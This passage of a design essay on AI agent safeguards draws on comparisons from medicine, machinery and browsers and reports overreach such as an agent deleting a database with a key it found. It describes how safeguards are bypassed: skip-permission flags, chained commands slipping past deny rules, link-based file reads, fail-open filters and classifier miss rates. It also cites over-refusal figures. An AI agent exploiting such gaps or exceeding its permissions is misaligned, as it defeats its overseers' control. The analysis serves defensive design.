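*Is unsafe an Achilles' Heel?* (2023) found unsafe code in 21,506 (21%) of the 103,516 packages on Rust's public registry, and many more packages depend on it indirectly. *Targeted Fuzzing for Unsafe Rust Code* (2025) cites earlier counts in which about 50% of libraries use unsafe code or depend on it, rising to 60% among the 500 most popular. Most programmers use unsafe code sparingly, though, and 90% of packages have fewer than 11 unsafe blocks.

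Memory errors in Rust are concentrated in unsafe code, but they often show up in safe code. Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Security Risks in the Rust Ecosystem*, studied 433 vulnerabilities of all kinds and found significantly more unsafe code in the vulnerable parts of packages than in the rest. Yet 95% of the affected functions were not marked unsafe, and 41.5% of those contained an unsafe block. *A Mixed-Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (2024) explains that memory errors typically appear in safe code but start in a faulty unsafe block beneath it. The compiler does not fully check that block for memory safety, so everyone who uses the function relies on the block's author to have written it correctly.

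AI tools are now finding many such errors. *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) reports audits of 19 packages that confirmed 213 cases of undefined behavior, in which the language no longer guarantees anything about what the program does. Callers could trigger 191 of them without writing `unsafe` themselves. The audits concentrated on packages that connect Rust to C code, where errors are especially likely. A broader scan, *UnsafeChecker* (2026), found potential bugs in 83 of roughly 10,000 randomly chosen packages. Errors also occur in Rust's standard library and compiler. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes errors in the library, which nearly every Rust program uses, and *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports a bug that let a five-line safe program read released memory.

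These totals don't show that Rust is as risky as C. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns that the two communities treat potential memory errors differently. Rust programmers blame a library if any safe program could trigger an error through it, whereas C programmers would often blame the caller. Android's figures allow a better comparison. About 4% of its Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. At the historical rate for C and C++, those lines alone would contain about 200 memory vulnerabilities, but Google has found one.

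Vander Stoep suspects that this is partly because unsafe blocks get extra scrutiny. The code for one of Android's radio systems had only two, and Google says the extra attention to them led reviewers to a possible bug. An escape hatch in an agent framework could have the same advantages if it were easy to search for and lifted only one restriction. Claude Code's `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` is easy to search for, but it lifts more than one restriction.

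### Well-formed actions that do harm

Rust prevents only the errors that its rules cover. In April 2026, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in uutils, a Rust version of the basic commands for copying, deleting and installing files. The compiler had caught none of them, according to Feedbagel's *44 CVEs in uutils*. The Rust consultancy corrode explains one in the `install` command, which deleted an old file and then created a new one at the same path. Both steps were valid and correctly typed, but between them an attacker could replace part of the path with a link, so that a program with high privileges wrote wherever the attacker chose.

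Many harmful actions by agents are of this kind, including the deletion at PocketOS and the intrusions during Anthropic's tests. Agents also need capabilities that can undermine a language's safety guarantees from outside the language. Hassnain and Stanford (2024) list five ways for safe Rust code to break memory safety, including four that rely on things coding agents routinely use: the file system, other commands, build settings and environment variables.

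It also helped Android's developers that reading released memory is wrong in every program, so a compiler can forbid it regardless of the program's purpose. A few deployment rules are nearly as general, such as requiring a monitor for every agent. But a ban on deleting databases would sometimes block what the user asked for.

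## Surveys and logs: how operators work around guards

People often look for a way around a safeguard that blocks work they want done. Companies that sell coding agents have begun to publish how often their users do this, and researchers have surveyed the users. Older studies of factory machines, hospital wards and web browsers examined the reasons more closely.

### Prompts that people approve

For most of its history, Claude Code asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. A careful user would also approve 97% if only three requests in a hundred deserved a refusal, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans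 the agent shows them, but people turn down plans for many reasons unrelated to danger.

An experiment in the same article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. That doesn't explain the decline within a session, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who click quickly.

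Experienced users are more likely to let an agent run without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is probably partly right, but the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow or excessive (17%). Users who interrupted for these reasons were steering the work rather than catching dangerous commands.

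Surveys suggest that many people know they don't read permission requests closely. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half (47.7%) believed they read requests carefully, 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time. The true figures are probably worse, because people tend to flatter themselves in such answers.

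Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its actions more closely than other developers do. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. A command can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the code, so code review would not reveal it.

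Code review may be weakening too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, compared reviewers' early and late decisions on changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Approval rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while the reviewers' comments became less thorough. The rise persisted after the researchers controlled for calendar time, which makes better agents a less likely explanation, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period.

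### Flags that switch the prompts off

Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex each have a flag that lets the agent run commands without asking, with a name that serves as a warning to the person typing it. Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions` starts a session in a mode called `bypassPermissions`. Gemini CLI's flag is `--yolo`, and Codex's is `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, which also turns off the sandbox.

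Many people seem willing to turn guards off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. Some of these sessions must be harmless, since Anthropic recommends the mode only for isolated environments, such as a container with nothing valuable in it. However, Anthropic hasn't published how many of the sessions ran in one.

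An administrator can remove the option by setting `disableBypassPermissionsMode` to `"disable"`. The setting works in any settings file, but users can delete it from their own. It is much stronger in the organisation's managed settings, which override every other settings file and the command line. A downloaded project can't turn on bypass mode. If its settings specify `bypassPermissions`, the session starts in manual mode instead, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Even in bypass mode, Anthropic says, Claude Code still blocks any tool or command that a rule denies.

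Users can get nearly the same result less conspicuously by writing an allow-rule, which approves a type of command in advance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those who wrote rules. A rule like `Bash(python:*)` permits almost anything despite looking narrow, because a Python program can delete files and send data. If an administrator disables bypass mode and changes nothing else, users may write more of these rules.

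Few projects write down agent permissions for everyone who works on them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files in public repositories and found explicit permissions in 31 (0.5%), compared with 33.39% of GitHub workflow files. This gap overstates the neglect, because some of the agent files are written instructions, which wouldn't be expected to list permissions, and many users keep their permissions in private settings. Still, a newcomer to one of these projects usually inherits no limits from it.

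### Fewer prompts, or none

A sandbox removes the need for many prompts, because a command that can't reach anything valuable doesn't need approval. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its own use. However, Anthropic calls its sandbox safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability has to be configured and any job that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

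Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, a second model that decides whether each action may go ahead. It works in three tiers:

1. Actions that only read, and those that a narrow allow-rule covers, go ahead at once. Auto mode ignores broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review and undo them later.
3. The classifier judges everything else. It sees the user's messages and the proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision. A fast first check flags anything doubtful, and a slower one reasons about what the first has flagged.

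If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The first check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second reduced this to 0.4% but raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

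*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim is clear but the permitted scope is not, and found far worse results.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions by its employees' agents | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – |
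| Anthropic, the commands shown to the testers | 11% | – |
| Ji and colleagues, actions the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | – |

Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and don't think their figures contradict Anthropic's. Anthropic has also strengthened the classifier since the April test. Even so, deployers shouldn't expect the better rates to hold for vague requests, which are common in real work.

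Anthropic also commissioned a prompt injection test, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode, so the test shows little about what the mode adds. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, asked for more independent confirmation.

The classifier is clearly an improvement for users who would otherwise have switched the prompts off. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, and later for every plan. It still works by refusal, since the agent can state the dangerous command, but users have less reason to bypass it because it rarely interrupts them.

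Vendors' settings can make it unclear whether a person or the software reviews an action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. When they set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, the software sometimes approved an action itself without telling them, so a deployer would be mistaken to record such a setting as human approval.

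### Rules that people write for themselves

Another way to reduce prompts is to let users decide in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as adding travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

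| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Users' own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection from them. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and only 16 to "never". The "ask" rules left them to decide when each request came up, which they had hoped to avoid, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreaching requests.

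The categories help explain the choice of "Ask." The task required booking a ride to the airport, so a participant who never allowed spending would have blocked the ride along with the insurance. "Ask" was the only setting that suited both. Participants might have answered more decisively if the format had separated the ride from other purchases.

The first two groups saw all seven overreaching requests, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether people read more carefully when they see fewer prompts. In this study they did not, but the session was short, at 18 actions, and no one had real money at stake.

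### Defeated machine guards

In 2006, the HVBG, the federation of German accident insurers for industry, published a survey on the defeat of protective devices on machines. It estimated that about 37% of these devices on metalworking machines were defeated permanently or some of the time, and that this contributed to about a quarter of accidents at those machines. The figures are approximate because they come from safety specialists' answers rather than inspections, but they are high enough to show that the practice isn't limited to a few reckless workers.

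The insurers looked for causes in the machines as well as the workers. An operator who is setting up a machine or clearing a jam may need to see the tool moving, which a closed guard prevents. The insurers' scheme for predicting this problem became an annex to the 2013 edition of ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks. The designer lists every task people perform on the machine and checks whether they can do it with the guard working. The designer then rates what people would gain by defeating the guard, such as speed, a better view or fewer interruptions. If a task is impossible with the guard in place, the designer should expect somebody to defeat the guard and should change the machine.

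Nothing in the method is specific to metalworking. For an agent framework, the form might begin like this:

| Job | Possible with the safeguard on? | Gain from bypassing it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug while the developer watches | Yes | Fewer interruptions |
| Run a long job overnight, with prompts on | No, it waits at the first prompt | The job is finished by morning |
| Use a website missing from the allow-list | Only after an administrator adds it | A wait of hours or days |
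| Investigate a fault that occurs only in production | No, if the format has no such deployment | The fault gets fixed |

The second and fourth rows predict bypassing almost regardless of who the user is. A designer can fill in such a table before anyone has used the tool, instead of waiting for incidents.

### Barcodes on the doorframe

Hospitals use barcodes to check that each patient gets the right drug. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the medication, and the software gives a warning if they don't match the doctor's order. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied how this worked in practice at five hospitals in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). They watched and interviewed nurses, attended meetings and analysed override logs. Nurses overrode alerts for 4.2% of patients and 10.3% of medications.

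The researchers identified 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause. Many of the causes were mundane. Patients still needed their drugs when barcodes were smudged, torn or missing, wristbands got soaked or chewed, batteries ran down, or the wireless signal dropped.

Some nurses kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, doorframes or their own belts and scanned those instead. This is more dangerous than an override, which at least appears in the record, because the software records a successful check of a patient nobody has checked. Likewise, if a launcher accepts a dummy monitor, the deployment description is valid and the log shows no problem.

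### Browser warnings with and without a way through

Web browsers have produced the largest records of how people react to warnings. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, analysed more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox showed. The table gives the share that users clicked through.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
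| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People therefore don't ignore all warnings. They mostly heeded the first two, which usually indicate a real danger. A certificate warning often has a harmless cause, such as an expired certificate or a wrong clock on the user's computer. The difference between the browsers suggests that design matters too, although Firefox remembered exceptions by default, so its users had to click through repeat warnings less often.

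Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice prominent and put the link to proceed behind an extra click. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt and colleagues reported that nearly 30% more of all users turned back, even though the new text did little to improve their understanding of the threat. Making a bypass less convenient can evidently reduce its use considerably, even if it remains available.

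A website can instruct browsers to accept only properly secured connections, and if the certificate then fails, Chrome offers no button to continue. Users could still get through by typing a hidden phrase that Chrome's developers had built in, while the warning was on the screen. The phrase spread through blogs and social media. In 2018 the developers changed it to `thisisunsafe` to discourage misuse, but users soon shared the new phrase too. It is hard to establish how many people used the phrase or opened the page in a different browser, because a browser's logs don't record what users do after they leave it. A strict launcher's logs would also miss what operators do outside the launcher.

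### Why people do it

Lost time is the most obvious cause of workarounds. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using an agent. A developer who answered 100 prompts a day at five seconds each would spend about eight minutes a day on them, or 35 hours over 250 working days. Bypassing the prompts is in the developer's interest unless they expect to suffer personal harm that outweighs those 35 hours. The company, which doesn't have to answer the prompts, may stand to lose far more than the developer if they are bypassed.

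False alarms make each prompt seem less worth reading. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's public interface for developers appeared to be irreversible, so if prompts were meant to catch only irreversible actions, a prompt before every action would be unnecessary 124 times out of 125. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, say the coding tool Cursor uses an automatic reviewer partly because people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Doctors respond similarly to drug warnings. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that they overrode 49% to 96% of safety alerts, depending on the study.

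The hardest cause of workarounds to remove is legitimate work that the system can't express. A nurse who can't scan a wristband, or a machinist who has to watch the tool turn, can't solve the problem by being more patient. A prompt only slows such work down, but a configuration format that can't express it gives people a reason to abandon the tool and all its other safeguards.

Bypassing a safeguard usually has no bad consequences, and each shortcut that ends well makes the next seem safer. Bypasses also often go unnoticed, since only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did. Knowing about the danger doesn't appear to deter developers as consequences would. Of those who had heard of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't.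 Heavier use explains at most part of this gap, which remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more such approvals than others for six of the seven types of action.

### Exceptions that someone has to sign

Some legitimate work will fall outside the rules, so a designer can provide an official way to make exceptions. Commonly, a named person takes responsibility, gives a reason, gets access for a limited time, and leaves an entry in a log that somebody reviews. Hospitals call this "breaking the glass". A doctor can immediately open the record of a patient outside their usual responsibility by giving a reason, and the hospital checks afterwards.

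Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a month of logs from Norwegian hospitals where staff could open patient records through an exception to the usual access controls. The exception had become a normal way of working. About 43% of roughly 12,000 users had used it, and they had opened the records of 54% of about 99,000 patients.

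It had also stopped working as a deterrent. A reviewer who spent one minute on each of the roughly 54,000 patients concerned would need 900 hours, more than five people work in a month. The reasons staff gave were little help, because they picked them from a list or typed something uninformative. Most of the access was probably proper, which made the improper access hard to find. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that nobody could feasibly audit the log for misuse.

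Expiry is the feature that agent software most often lacks. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw folder access that a user had granted. New sessions started without the access, but an old session kept it when reopened. Only six of the 21 proposed systems in their review clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. Claude Code lets users bypass permission checks with or without expiry. The bypass ends with the session when a user types `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, but `bypassPermissions` saved as a personal default applies until somebody deletes it.

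Some exceptions stay rare, as Android's unsafe Rust blocks have, probably because the ordinary rules cover nearly all the work and reviewers look closely at the rest. The Norwegian hospitals had neither advantage. Removing the exception would not have solved their problem, and researchers who tested a drug alert with no immediate override had to end the trial early because the alert delayed treatment that patients needed.

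Røstad and Edsberg thought the log would be more useful for improving the access rules. It showed the kinds of access that staff regularly needed but the ordinary rules didn't allow, so the hospitals could add those to the rules and keep the exception for unexpected needs. A team that maintains a deployment format could do the same. If a third of all exceptions are for overnight jobs, the format needs an overnight deployment with its own restrictions. Reviewers can then read the remaining entries.

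## Trials and tests: where refusal fails

Hospitals have tested refusal more rigorously than AI companies have, because researchers could randomly assign doctors to different versions of the same prescribing software. In the best-known trial, refusal changed what doctors did far more than a warning did, but the researchers had to withdraw the refusal after six months.

### A nearly absolute stop on two drugs

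Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to have bleeding complications. Prescribing software usually warns doctors about such combinations, but it gives so many warnings that doctors often ignore them.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, distinguishes a soft stop, which only shows an alert, from a hard stop, which blocks the order. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both drugs. They deliberately made certifying inconvenient.

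The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the new stop or to the existing practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. They counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| Group | Alerts | Drug not reordered within ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 (57.2%) |
| Pharmacist's warning | 148 | 20 (13.5%) |

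After statistical adjustment, the odds of reordering were about an eighth as high with the stop (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). This is strong evidence that refusing changes behavior more than warning does. However, a clinician who reordered the drug after 15 minutes counted as a success, and clinicians still reordered it within ten minutes for 83 of the 194 alerts.

The university's review board ended the trial because the stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin, for up to three days, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. None of them came to harm. The same board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the stop was so obviously better that it would be unethical to give some patients' doctors only the usual warning.

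If the stop had worked no better than the pharmacist's warning, clinicians would have dropped about 26 of the 194 orders instead of 111. So the stop prevented roughly 85 orders and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled, which can't be determined from a count of prescriptions.

An engineer who needs to run an agent with production credentials during an outage, while the monitor is also down, is in much the same position as those patients' doctors. The launcher's refusal to start the agent would be correct on almost any other day.

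### Later reviews of hard stops

Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, most of which interrupted the clinician. Prescribing improved in 58 of them. It improved in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies but only 8 of the 13 randomized trials, so the weaker designs may exaggerate the benefit. They noted unintended consequences in only one randomized trial, Strom's, but most of the others did not report patient outcomes.

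According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, a Yale review of 32 articles found that hard stops did better than soft ones in three of the four studies that compared them, but no study compared how often patients came to harm. When one hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy before they could finish a note, they avoided the template, and the purpose appeared in the records no more often than before. In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. A deployer could similarly bypass the launcher or describe a live database as a test database.

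Staff accepted hard stops more readily when the designers involved them, revised the software several times and responded quickly to complaints. One study attributed the good reception of its hard stop to how rarely it appeared.

Some hospitals went further and made an order impossible to enter. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes three studies in which the option to place a certain order was removed from the software or from a clinician's list of tests. Clinicians ordered fewer laboratory tests and spending fell. Both results were nearly inevitable once the option was gone, and neither shows whether any patient missed a test they needed.

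### Rules that match text

A doctor's order names a drug, so the software can identify what it is refusing. But a checker for an agent's commands often has only the text of the command, and many different texts can have the same effect.

*The Receipt Was Lying* (Rowan, 2026), a post written in the voice of a coding agent, describes a failure of this kind in Claude Code. A user could write a rule that forbade a file-deleting command, but the checker compared the rule only with the first command in a line. Coding agents routinely chain several commands, so a forbidden command later in the line could run with no attacker involved.

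The agent's operator reported the problem and proposed a fix. Anthropic closed the report and replied that such rules are "a convenience mechanism to constrain well-intentioned agent actions" and that a hard limit belongs in the operating system or a sandbox. Rowan concedes that a sandbox is more robust but objects that users didn't know how little the rules covered. The objection seems fair, since the agent in the report was well-intentioned and the rule still failed to constrain it.

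According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now checks every part of a chained command, including nested commands. But it still matches rules against the command's text, so a rule covers the way the agent usually writes a command and can miss the same program started another way. Anthropic says such a rule is not a security boundary around the program.

Other checkers have had the same weakness. In the forum post *Chained commands (&&) bypass yolo mode "denylist"*, a user of the coding tool Cursor describes forbidding a command that cleared caches, which took 15 minutes per platform to rebuild. The agent usually ran the command in a chain after another one, so the rule didn't apply. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) records a since-fixed flaw in Claude Code's file rules that let the agent read a forbidden file through a link with a different name.

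Developers can repair each gap as someone finds it, but Franco and Gershenson's proof implies that no checker can recognise every program with a given effect. Claude Code can avoid this problem by removing a tool from what the model is shown, which it does when a rule forbids the whole tool. A rule against a pattern leaves the tool available and blocks only matching calls. Removing the shell therefore closes every gap in the rules about shell commands, but the agent also loses everything else it used the shell for.

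### Steps that are safe only alone

A checker can understand each action correctly and still miss the harm, because the harm comes from a combination. Odersky and colleagues make this criticism of both permission rules and requests for approval. Suppose a support agent may read customer records and may email customers:

1. The agent opens Alice's record. The checker finds a rule that permits reading records and allows it.
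2. The agent emails Bob and includes Alice's address. The checker finds a rule that permits emailing customers and allows it.

Neither rule mentions the other action, so the checker has nothing to refuse.

Repeating one permitted action can also do harm. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, gives a sample policy that lets an agent issue a refund if the amount is under $500. Ten refunds of $499 on the same order would each pass, for a total of $4,990. Brooker also describes a limit of one refund per order, but the sample code doesn't include it. To enforce that limit, the checker or the refund tool needs a record of earlier refunds.

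An agent with 20 tools has 400 possible pairs of consecutive calls, counting a tool followed by itself, and 8,000 sequences of three. Nobody is likely to review them all. A checker that tracks what the agent has read can refuse the email to Bob, but it will also refuse many harmless emails. In the experiments with ELBA, agents completed at least a third fewer tasks under a policy that tracked data this way than they did without it.

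### Checkers that fail open

The checker also has to be running. Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, passes prompts and answers through a filter for harmful content. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request still completes without filtering. The response carries the usual success code, and only an error message in the filter's results shows the problem. If the filter failed on 0.1% of a million daily requests, a thousand unfiltered answers would each day reach programs that might treat them as filtered.

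Microsoft advises developers to check for the error. As with the sealed sandbox, a type would make this check hard to forget if the rest of the program accepted only a `FilteredAnswer`.

Failing open can be reasonable for an application that suggests recipes, since a filter outage would otherwise stop the whole service. It is harder to defend when an agent acts on the answer. Yet the repair that Rowan's operator wrote for chained commands also fails open, letting through any command it can't interpret so as not to block legitimate work. Claude Code's own check for read-only commands instead asks for approval when it can't fully interpret one.

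### Refusals that drive people away

A stricter checker can cause the next failure by leading users to loosen their rules. In *Stop asking me* (2026), a Claude Code user describes writing more than 80 rules to permit ordinary commands and spending a week on the colons, spaces and wildcards. Requests for approval continued because the agent kept chaining commands together. One chain changed folder, fetched a project's latest changes and listed the first few, which the user thought of as one harmless operation. In April the user gave up and replaced the detailed rules with a broad permission.

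Checking every part of a chain is the right response to the problem Rowan describes. But Claude Code can then run a chain without asking only if every part is allowed, so one unfamiliar part interrupts the user. If these interruptions lead people to stop using the closer check, it may protect them less than a looser one would.

Similarly, content filters can block harmless text that contains the same words as a dangerous message. A company that makes dictation software for psychologists and psychiatrists complained to Microsoft that safety filtering blocked routine clinical notes, including notes that a patient had no intention of self-harm. Exact wording makes such notes more useful.

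### When the model refuses

A model can refuse even if the deployer has turned off the filter around it. Yoshioka, a user of Azure OpenAI, reported in August 2025 that requests were still refused after the content filters were disabled. A moderator on Microsoft's forum thought the model itself was probably refusing. A deployer therefore has two safeguards, each with its own faults, and changing the settings of one doesn't control the other.

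Some models refuse less reliably than others. In Odersky and colleagues' trials, MiniMax M2.5 gave unprotected secrets to malicious users far more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, so replacing one model with another can weaken a deployment even if its rules stay the same. Attackers also write prompts, such as elaborate role-play, to make a model do what it was trained to avoid. Microsoft offers an optional classifier to detect such prompts.

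Models also decline harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. For agents, the most relevant figures come from Claude Code's auto mode, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's test and 31.9% in Ji and colleagues' test. If each block is independent, even at the lower rate an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of being wrongly blocked at least once (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰). At the higher rate, it would be unlikely to complete ten harmless actions without a block.

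### What refusal does better

Refusal can take account of context. An order for warfarin and the antibiotic may be a mistake for one patient but necessary for another, as it is for some patients with HIV. Emptying a folder may be routine in a test copy and disastrous in the live system. A format can allow one case and exclude the other only if its designer foresaw the difference and included a field for it. A person or a model that reads the request may be able to distinguish the cases even if nobody foresaw the difference.

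A refusal can also include a reason. When a Claude Code user denies an action, they can add a comment, which the agent receives as the reason and then continues working. Without a comment, the agent usually stops. Unlike a type error, which identifies only what didn't fit, a colleague's comment can explain the organisation's concern and suggest another way to do the job.

An override lets someone get past a refusal in an emergency. The stop in Strom's trial had an override and still delayed treatment, so an override has to be quick as well as available. That conflicts with making it inconvenient enough to discourage careless use. One compromise is "breaking the glass", where the user can override the refusal immediately and the override is reviewed afterwards.

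Type checking can't catch some harms. An agent that may write to customers can insult one of them or promise a refund that the company doesn't offer. To a compiler, each message is valid text, and the function that sends it has every permission it needs. A filter, a model or a person has to read the message, and will sometimes misjudge it. In arguing for fixed limits, Brooker concentrates on what agents do and mostly sets aside what they say.

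### Limits outside the model

Brooker's January 2026 argument for fixed limits starts from the reason people use agents, which is their flexibility. Ordinary software stops when it meets a case its programmers didn't plan for, whereas an agent looks for another way to reach its goal. Restrictions inside the agent, such as instructions in its prompt, have to work against this flexibility. Brooker thinks they help an agent succeed more often but are not enough for safety.

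Brooker would instead put the agent in a "box", a layer of exact rules outside it:

1. The agent runs in an isolated environment that can send data only to a gateway.
2. The gateway offers the agent a chosen set of tools. The agent has no way to call any others.
3. For each call to a permitted tool, the gateway applies a policy, written in Cedar, and refuses the call if the policy doesn't allow it.

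If the policy allows only one refund per order, up to the original price, the company knows the most it can lose on any order, whatever a prompt injection leads the agent to attempt. This kind of box would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, because the agent could not have used the key it found to contact the hosting company directly.

The box both withholds tools and refuses calls. Without a tool, the agent can't request the action, while a policy refuses requests the agent can still make. Unlike a model's refusal, the policy's refusal is exact, so the same call under the same policy gets the same result however persuasive the agent's reasoning is. Brooker works on Amazon's products of this kind, but the argument doesn't depend on whose gateway a deployer uses.

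The gateway's protection depends on its rules and the tools it permits. Brooker notes that a permitted tool must not have exploitable side effects. Amazon's software can translate policies from ordinary language into Cedar, which helps people who don't know Cedar, but if the translation is wrong, the gateway will still enforce it.

### Choosing between them

A rough calculation shows when a fixed limit is worth its cost. Suppose that a share *p* of some type of request would do harm. Each harmful request that gets through costs *H*, and each harmless one that a safeguard blocks costs *B*. A fixed limit blocks them all, at an average cost of (1 − *p*)*B* per request. A checker that misses a share *m* of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the harmless ones has an average cost of *pmH* + (1 − *p*)*fB*. The fixed limit costs less when

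*H* / *B* > (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) / (*pm*).

At the rates from Anthropic's test of auto mode, *m* = 17% and *f* = 0.4%, and with one harmful request in 1,000, a fixed limit is better if the harm is more than about 5,900 times the loss from a blocked request. If a blocked request takes five minutes of an engineer's time, that is about 490 hours of work, which the loss of a production database could easily exceed. If half the requests are harmful, the harm only has to be about six times the loss. A worse checker also strengthens the case for a fixed limit. With Ji and colleagues' rates of 70.3% and 31.9%, and one harmful request in 1,000, the harm has to be about 970 times the loss.

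A fixed limit is better than refusal when the harm is severe, the designer can define it in advance, and the request has few legitimate uses. Running an agent with production credentials and no monitor usually meets these conditions. Refusal is better when context determines whether the request is legitimate, and it often is. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, similarly recommends hard stops for the most serious drug interactions and allergies, along with changes to the rules that produce irrelevant alerts.

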